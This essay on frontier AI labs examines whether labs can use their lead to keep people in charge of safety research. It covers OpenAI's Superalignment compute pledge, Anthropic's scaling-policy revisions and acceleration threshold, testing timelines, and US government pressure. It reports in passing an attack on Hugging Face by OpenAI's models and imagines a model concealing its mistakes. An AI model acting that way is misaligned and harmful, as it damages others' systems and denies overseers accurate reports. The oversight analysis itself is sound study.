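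Two weeks is long enough for a standard outside test. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, spent eight days on two early versions of GPT-5.5. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These testers were often working to a release date and might well have used more time if they'd had it.

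Testers working from a prepared list of questions can be that quick, but investigating a surprising answer takes longer. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks. A team that found odd behaviour on day ten of the wait would have about two working days to understand it before the model could start helping to build its successor. The 14-day wait ends on schedule whatever people have found, so it isn't a gate. The delay to pre-training is closer to one, since Anthropic has at least promised to extend it if the work isn't ready.

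For two weeks, the exemption for safety work gives safety researchers a better model than capabilities researchers have, which lets them catch up a little. Whether people get more of a say depends on how the safety researchers use that time. They could study the new model, or have it run a thousand safety experiments and read the summaries.

### Now or later

A lab can spend its lead only once, so it has to choose when. AI Futures Project makes a good case for waiting. Going too fast is more dangerous when AI is already automating most research, and smarter AI can do more of the safety work during the extra time. The group proposes limiting capabilities research to a small share of a company's computing power, which it considers better than no slowdown. But it would prefer well-run limits on risk, as estimated by outside assessors, partly because a constant share gains most of its extra time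 while models are still fairly weak. A rule allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research would instead slow progress more at higher levels of capability.

However, waiting can reduce how long a lab can stop before rivals catch up. If a three-month lead stays the same size in capability while rivals go from two to four times the reference pace, the lab can stop completely for 1.5 months now, but for only about three weeks if it waits. Waiting is then worthwhile only if each later week does more than twice as much good. If the gap widens in step with everyone's pace, waiting doesn't shorten the stop.

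A week of lead could easily be worth twice as much later to a lab that plans to let AI do its safety research. A lab that wants people to direct that research gains less by waiting. Better AI would still help it by running experiments and finding errors, but people won't read or think any faster in 2028 than they do now, and they will have more to read. They may also need to have studied today's models to understand later ones. However, a mistaken judgment would do more harm later, which is a strong reason to keep some of the lead in reserve.

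A lab that saves its lead for later may also never use it. AI Futures Project, writing mainly about governments, warns that leaders may change their minds, and that AI may pass more dangerous levels before everyone agrees it has reached the one meant to trigger the slowdown. It adds that a government that has already slowed AI once will know how to do it again and will have set a precedent. These points seem just as true of a company, which always has another model to finish before it slows down.

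The group proposes to start aggressive pacing at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think aggressive pacing would clearly help today, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They all support trying a moderate version now to learn how to do it.

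The same compromise looks reasonable for a single lab. The lab can spend a small part of its lead now on learning which decisions need a person and training people to make them, and save the rest for a model that worries its staff. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a small trial of this kind if the company recorded what people found each time and whether two weeks had been enough.

### Theft and imitation

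A lab can also lose its lead while saving it for later. Rivals can steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it themselves. They can also distil it by training their own model on its answers. Stolen weights wipe out the lead in one day. If the chance of theft were 10% each month, an invented figure, the lead would have a 53% chance of surviving six months and a 28% chance of surviving a year. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, and warns that China might get superhuman AI right after they do.

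This looks like an argument for spending a lead early, before someone steals it. It is also an argument for spending it on security. The group suggests that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead of China at the capability levels that matter most, because there would be less to steal until security improved. Anthropic's restricted clusters fit this reasoning. They don't directly support human judgment, but a lab whose weights are stolen also loses time its staff would have had to use their judgment.

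Imitation can even make a lead last longer once the leader slows down. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has a raw lead of only four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. In the formula, a six-month lead that lasts twelve months after the leader stops gives a *g* of 0.5, meaning that China would move at half the reference pace without a leader to copy.

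Amodei writes of his own company, Anthropic, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If rivals get much of their speed from copying the leader, a leader that slows down also slows them, so it can use more human judgment before losing its lead than the simple arithmetic implies. This helps much less against a rival that does its own frontier research, and a lab narrowly in the lead has to assume that its nearest rival can keep going without it. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would lose some ideas and competitive pressure, but it could carry on with its own models, staff and computers.

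## Do labs keep their safety promises under pressure?

A lab can promise to use its lead to keep humans in charge of safety research, but the promise only matters if the lab keeps it when rivals are catching up. The closest precedents are OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research and Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

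In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and it aimed to build an automated alignment researcher that could do much of the work. OpenAI pledged that, during those four years, 20% of the computing power it had obtained so far would go to this work. This was a promise to spend scarce resources on safety while rivals spent theirs on capabilities. A lab that keeps people in charge of safety research has to do the same, although this pledge did not include keeping them in charge.

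The team lasted ten months. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people who knew the team's work all said it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, which is extra capacity between the quarterly budgets. In December 2023 the team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic later gave to its agents. But one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

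Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned the same week, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research had become harder and harder. OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded them into its broader research arm instead of isolating them. Holmes sees some merit in this but thinks critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will give safety enough priority.

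Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike spoke under his own name, though, and he had an attractive alternative to resigning. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, points out that Leike and Sutskever could both have moved to well-paid, prestigious work on making AI more capable. Leike's resignation is better evidence of concern about safety than Sutskever's, because Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, six months earlier and had other reasons to leave.

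### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI denies breaking its 20% compute pledge. In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, it wrote that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI dedicated the compute to solving "superintelligence alignment", called the new team its chief research bet and expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI had also introduced the team and the 20% as a single effort, and Salib, a law professor, took the pledge to mean 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for the team. In the letter, OpenAI also widened the purpose to "AI safety", which could include everyday work such as teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

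Like the purpose, the amount was unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The 20% was also based on the compute OpenAI held in mid-2023, so it becomes a smaller share of the total whenever OpenAI buys more.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its stock every year, so that it has 800 in the fourth. These are the shares of its current compute that safety research would get:

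| What the lab means by 20% | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever it has that year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the original stock, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original stock, every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% of the original stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

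Someone who expects a fifth of the lab's compute could get only a fifteenth of what they expected, and the lab could still claim to have kept its promise. The doubling is hypothetical, but faster growth would widen the gap.

If OpenAI had to give its Superalignment team 20% of its 2023 compute every year, it broke the pledge in the first year. If it could provide most of the compute at the end, nobody can call the pledge broken before July 2027, more than three years after the team closed. A promise to keep "20% of safety decisions" with people would be ambiguous too. As agents make more decisions, the lab would have to say whether it meant 20% of today's decisions or of next year's, and who counts them.

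### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that ties safeguards to what its models can do. The policy groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more dangerous. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. Otherwise, it first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirm that the model didn't need stricter ones. By 2025, the policy also required new security protections before the release of any model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or that sped up AI progress too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

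Anthropic met this requirement the first time it applied. In May 2025, safety evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, and Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept a related promise as written. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4, including tests to give early warning of more dangerous models, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF on its website, but its main list of changes did not explicitly mention it.

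Version 3.0, released in February 2026, went much further by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Since Amodei thinks leading American labs are often only a few months apart, Anthropic could argue at almost any time that it lacked a significant lead.

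Some commitments still apply whatever rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists a promise to keep at least ASL-3 protections on models that reach the chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Anthropic also promises that if a model becomes capable of high-stakes sabotage, it will describe what the model can do and how it is monitored. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls "ambitious but achievable". But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the whole policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

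Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, improve what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The person who led the rewrite was more direct in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Many people still believed that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone if necessary, and the post acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. According to thezvi, many people relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

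### Do rigid promises age badly?

The best general defence of such revisions predates version 3.0. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that AI companies should treat early safety commitments like the first release of a product. Researchers could easily take decades to understand AI risks as well as other industries understand theirs. A company that waits until then will have no safety rules when it needs them, so it should publish rough ones, see what goes wrong and improve them. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggests that critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions.

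This argument is persuasive for promises about methods. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would best reveal a dangerous model, and a company that had to keep using that year's tests would waste a lot of effort. Revisions can also make a rule harder to evade. Anthropic issued version 3.1 partly because readers had noticed that the earlier wording about AI doubling the rate of progress could mean two things.

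A promise to stop is different, because its purpose is to bind a company when it would rather carry on. If the company can revise the promise at that point, outsiders are relying on its judgment, just as they would be without a promise. The person who led the rewrite for version 3.0 had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the timing doesn't suggest a last-minute attempt to escape the promise. But Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, and by November it was telling investors that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross one of the policy's thresholds.

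### Crossing the acceleration threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company can build a model able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, a much higher bar than the entry-level researcher used in 2025. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that its models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace.

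Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, so hiring more staff or buying more computers isn't enough. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count by itself.

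In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

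The two November statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole research effort. But the episode shows that a numerical threshold can settle very little. A factor of 1.97 is no safer than a factor of 2, and METR's later estimate of the speed-up was far too uncertain to distinguish the two. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read its report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have used the uncertainty to delay a decision for months. It deserves some credit for acting on a forecast instead, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished.

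Anthropic doesn't have to pause now that it has met the threshold, but its policy commits it to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, which it calls having "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments that combine interpretability with adversarial testing. Its risk reports will describe its progress, and outsiders will review them. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

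None of these plans requires a person to understand a piece of safety research before the lab acts on it. Yet Anthropic warns in the same filing that it may lose visibility into some of its own processes, to the point that no person or group could easily understand and control them. "Eyes on everything" might reveal misbehaviour, but it would do little to help people remain able to judge the research. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development might require slower progress in capabilities, particularly when AI itself is driving that progress. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run fits that view, but the policy does not seem to have required the delay.

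The mild consequences may have made the announcement easier. Under the 2025 rules, a finding of too much acceleration would have required new security protections before release, so Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to keep its estimate at 1.97. Now it can admit to crossing the threshold without delaying a product. The admission is useful to governments and other labs, but it doesn't give Anthropic's safety researchers any more time.

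### When a rival goes first

Anthropic's safeguards depend on what other labs do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said theirs might too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

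These clauses assume that a lab should judge its model by the risk it adds. If a rival's unprotected model already lets people build a weapon, protecting a second model with the same ability prevents little harm and still costs its developer sales. As in Conitzer's race model, this reasoning is weaker when each lab's models can cause separate accidents.

A clause like this could also discourage rivals from cutting corners, much as the fear of a response does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the threat won't deter a lab that thinks safeguards are a waste of time, because that lab wouldn't mind if its competitors dropped theirs.

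The clauses can also set off a chain reaction. Suppose four labs have each promised to keep people in charge of safety research unless a rival automates it. If one lab automates, a second may do the same, and the third and fourth can then each cite two rivals, so the least careful lab sets the standard for all four. A lab doesn't even need to be sure that a rival has automated, because labs can see little of how their rivals do research and each decides for itself whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change would at least make the chain reaction visible.

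Such a clause would defeat a promise to keep humans in charge of safety research, because it would release the lab when rivals fully automate, which is when the promise becomes hard to keep. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint in June about an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That may be too cynical about the rivals, but a lab that wants to keep people in charge even if no other lab does can't make its policy depend on its rivals.

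### Which promises held

Anthropic has met at least one of its Roadmap goals. In February 2026, it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

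| Promise | Was it clear what counted? | Who could check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 compute for safety | No | OpenAI | The team closed; OpenAI says it upholds the pledge |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3 | Yes | Anyone who read the policy | Anthropic dropped it |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards before releasing a model that needs them | Partly | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic kept it for Claude Opus 4 |
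| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Partly | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic dropped it |
| Anthropic: match its bug bounty by January 2027 | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic reports finishing early |

A clear test of whether a promise has been kept helps, but the promise to define ASL-4 had one and lapsed anyway. How much keeping a promise would hurt the business probably mattered more. Automated jailbreak hunting is useful to a company that sells AI models, and by May 2025 Anthropic had already built the ASL-3 protections, so keeping that promise meant turning them on. Pausing development would have put the whole business at risk. Five promises from two companies are too few to tell which factor mattered more, but keeping people in charge of safety research would be much closer to pausing development than to the other two in how much it hurt the business.

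Whether a lab keeps a promise also depends on who is responsible for it and what that person controls. Superalignment had two well-known leaders, but other executives decided how much compute it got. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for more, and he never went back to work at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Most of the sources said the compute shortage got worse from then on, while one said it had been there from the start.

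NDTV reported that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is its co-founder Sam McCandlish. Thezvi reads version 3.0 of the company's responsible scaling policy as also giving the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, a chance to veto big advances in capability. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the policy ultimately depends on them, and they would lose most from a pause.

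Outside checks were weakest where they might have helped most. Superalignment's former members were the obvious people to report a broken pledge, but OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and he promised to change it. METR's access to Anthropic's August report was more useful because it revealed the figure of 1.97. However, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some evidence, including the forecasts for future models on which the November decision partly rests.

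Anthropic has sometimes given up money for safety without having promised to. When the critic Nathan Calvin listed its retreats, Amodei replied with counterexamples, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices came at substantial cost. They are good evidence that Anthropic's current leaders will give up money for safety when they think it worthwhile, but not that they would keep a promise they no longer believed in. Calvin also complains that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal model use, where automated research happens.

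None of the five promises carried a penalty beyond bad publicity, whereas a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic revised its prospectus twice within fifteen days of first filing it. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. It also disclosed in the prospectus that it had crossed the acceleration threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish had promised to report publicly "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Anthropic gave investors the answer five days after that promise.

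## Do governments push labs to go faster?

A lab that wants to keep its safety promises may still face government pressure to go faster. American officials often describe AI as a race against China. On that view, a lab that slows down so that people can direct its safety research puts the country at a disadvantage.

### The national-security argument

President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The argument for speed is that AI able to do its own research will improve faster than AI that has to wait for people, and that better AI brings stronger cyber operations, weapons, intelligence and economic growth. On this view, China will automate its research as soon as it can, so if American labs keep people in charge, China may overtake them and stay ahead. A slowdown could also hurt the American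 economy. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year.

The argument is stronger if the rival is careless. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive Trump signed on 5 June, accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If they do research the same way, American caution could leave the labs with the least oversight building the world's most powerful systems. A lead over China also makes it easier to be cautious. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants to extend the American lead to give the country more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated research. It warns that limits enforced only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage.

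The risk of losing a lead to China is a much better argument against slowing a whole industry than against slowing one lab. A country's lead depends on its best lab, so if that lab slows down, the country loses at most that lab's lead over its second-best one. Suppose the leading American lab is six months ahead of China and another American lab is five months ahead. If the leader stopped altogether and the other lab kept pace with China, the American lead would shrink by one month. A rule that slowed every American lab would put all six months at risk. A government worried about China therefore has more reason to oppose such a rule than to pressure one careful lab to go faster, unless that lab supplies something the others can't.

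Speed is also less useful to a country that can't protect its models. IFP expects models and research advances to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services as labs automate. If China can steal a model soon after an American lab trains it, the United States takes the risk of developing it first and gets only a brief advantage.

A system that nobody controls may not give any country an advantage. IFP points to July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and warns that worse could follow if a model inclined to harmful actions took full charge of developing more advanced models. The presidential memorandum itself requires the military and intelligence agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A lab should find it easier to supply such a system if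 its staff understand its safety research than if they have only read the summaries.

Training a model first also doesn't guarantee using it first. The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures, partly to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national-security staff. While that gap exists, the military could gain a lot by adopting current models faster, and no lab would have to change how it does research for that to happen.

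It is also unclear how much full automation would speed up research. IFP thinks fully automated research might only continue the current trend, for example because labs run short of data. Keeping humans in charge would then put the country at little disadvantage. If automation does speed up research a lot, the national-security argument becomes stronger, but so does the case for having people check the results.

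The OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because of competition with other countries, but supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development worldwide.

### Is China racing?

The argument holds only if Chinese labs want to automate their research quickly and are close enough behind American labs to benefit. Estimates of the American lead range from four months to a year, so Chinese labs are plausibly close enough. There is much less evidence that they want to automate quickly.

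President Xi Jinping's public calls for cooperation are poor evidence of what Chinese labs are doing, because a country in second place benefits from open models and shared research whatever it plans to do with them. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own.

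The American government may not know much more. The presidential memorandum orders intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI. IFP wants them to set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology that could warn when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk. The government would hardly need such an organisation if it already had a clear view of Chinese AI.

The case for removing people from American research depends on what Chinese labs would do if American labs kept people involved. Even good evidence that China wants to lead in AI would not settle that question. If China would hold back as long as the United States did, the two countries are in something like Conitzer's stag hunt, and the United States could start a race by rushing to win it. If China would automate regardless, American restraint might only give China more time.

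A government can also protect its lead by slowing its rival. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced AI chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, aimed at restricting China's access to computing power abroad, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and its labs, with people in charge, move at 1.5 times some reference pace. If Chinese labs move at twice that reference pace, the lead lasts 12 months. If chip controls hold them to 1.75 times, it lasts 24 months. Smuggling would reduce the benefit, but with this approach the government gives labs more time for human judgment instead of asking them to give it up.

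### Five kinds of pressure

The American government has several ways to influence how fast labs move, and most of them affect products more directly than research.

| Means | Case | What it directly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Trump's remarks in September and November 2026 | Expectations about future policy |
| Procurement | The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of AI | Contract terms and, indirectly, how labs train models |
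| Compulsion | The ban on defence contractors doing business with Anthropic | Sales |
| Deregulation | Executive Order 14409 | Releases |
| Permits and power | Support for data centers at home and threats against building them abroad | Computing power for both research and products |

None of these measures requires a lab to remove people from its research, so any pressure to do so is indirect. The memorandum and the executive order don't address who should direct research inside a company, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what customers could do with Claude.

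Trump's September remark came a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether it should, and he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to "keep it that way". He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, which he said were about "things that won't happen", though he also said that "we can put guardrails". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a similar position in milder words, saying that he wanted "some guardrails" but that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat.

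On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States would oppose anything that would "control and stifle" AI, but also that "we have to watch it". He opposed "globalist regulation" according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), but "robust regulation" according to Business Standard. He probably said "globalist", since the Daily Jagran also reports that word. If so, he might still accept strong domestic rules, which opposition to "robust regulation" would presumably rule out.

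These remarks did not stop labs from slowing down. OpenAI announced its broadest pause of the year within two weeks of the September remark, and Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run eleven days after the November speech. A president's words may do more to discourage a lab from slowing down if it is counting on the government to slow its rivals too.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

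The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a government punishing a lab for limiting how its AI can be used. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered it to include "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused two days later.

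Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts these actions and calls the government's record justifying them "slim". Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

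Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic has won its case under one and lost under the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority read the second law as covering risks that involve no hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

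The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Anthropic could have had the same dispute with the Pentagon even if AI had done all the research behind Claude. But the appeals court's reasoning is more relevant to what happens inside a lab. The majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the government had dropped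 its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Steptoe reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Safety research helps determine when a model refuses, so a lab can now lose military business over decisions based on that research. That could discourage a lab from acting on some of its findings, but it gives the lab no reason to prefer that AI do the research, because the Pentagon would object just as much to a refusal designed by an AI.

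The June memorandum seems to turn part of the Pentagon's complaint into general policy. Agencies must make sure no company can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can make exceptions for up to a year.

This policy could matter a great deal for safety research. If a lab discovered six months after delivery that a model had been concealing its mistakes, it could withdraw the model from ordinary customers, but it would need the government's agreement to withdraw or retrain the version the military uses. That difficulty gives the lab more reason to have people examine the safety evidence before delivery. But the memorandum also tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay",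 which leaves less time for that examination.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration's main order on frontier models does not regulate research. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

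An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order would have gone further. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. In this case, companies pressed the government to let them move faster.

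A lab that takes part may have to delay early sales by up to a month, but it can use the model in its own research throughout. People at the lab could examine the model's safety evidence during that month without delaying the release further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that participants may face more probing questions about how they built the model and about the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Staff who understood the tests would be better prepared to answer.

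The scheme puts little pressure on a lab that wants to move fast, though. Companies can decline to take part, and the government's tests are for cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. A lab could complete the process without anyone checking whether a person had understood its alignment research.

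### Permits and power

Energy and construction policy may do more than any speech to put labs that keep humans in charge at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of a lab that spends 40% of the original working time waiting for experiments, a rival that also automates the human work is about 22% faster. If both labs get enough new computers to halve the waiting, the rival becomes about 41% faster. The careful lab's speed disadvantage nearly doubles, even though nobody has told it to remove its people.

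ABC News reported that Trump has supported data centers even as politicians in both parties have distanced themselves and many communities have tried to block them. IFP also wants Congress to make sure companies can build data centers in the United States and get enough electricity for them. It sees this as a way to extend the lead over China and gain time to manage the risks of automated research. More American computing power could give the country more room to slow down, but it could also give each lab more to lose by waiting for its staff.

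Some of the administration's policy on data centers could slow labs down. On 20 November, Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build them abroad, according to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He argued that China would otherwise take them. If a lab can't build enough data centers at home, such penalties would leave it with less computing power.

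### Pressure to slow down

The administration has also forced a lab to hold back. By July 2026 it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, the Congressional Research Service reported. The same administration had punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude. Officials seem to want powerful AI that is available to the government but not to attackers. A lab can meet both demands whether or not people are in charge of its safety research.

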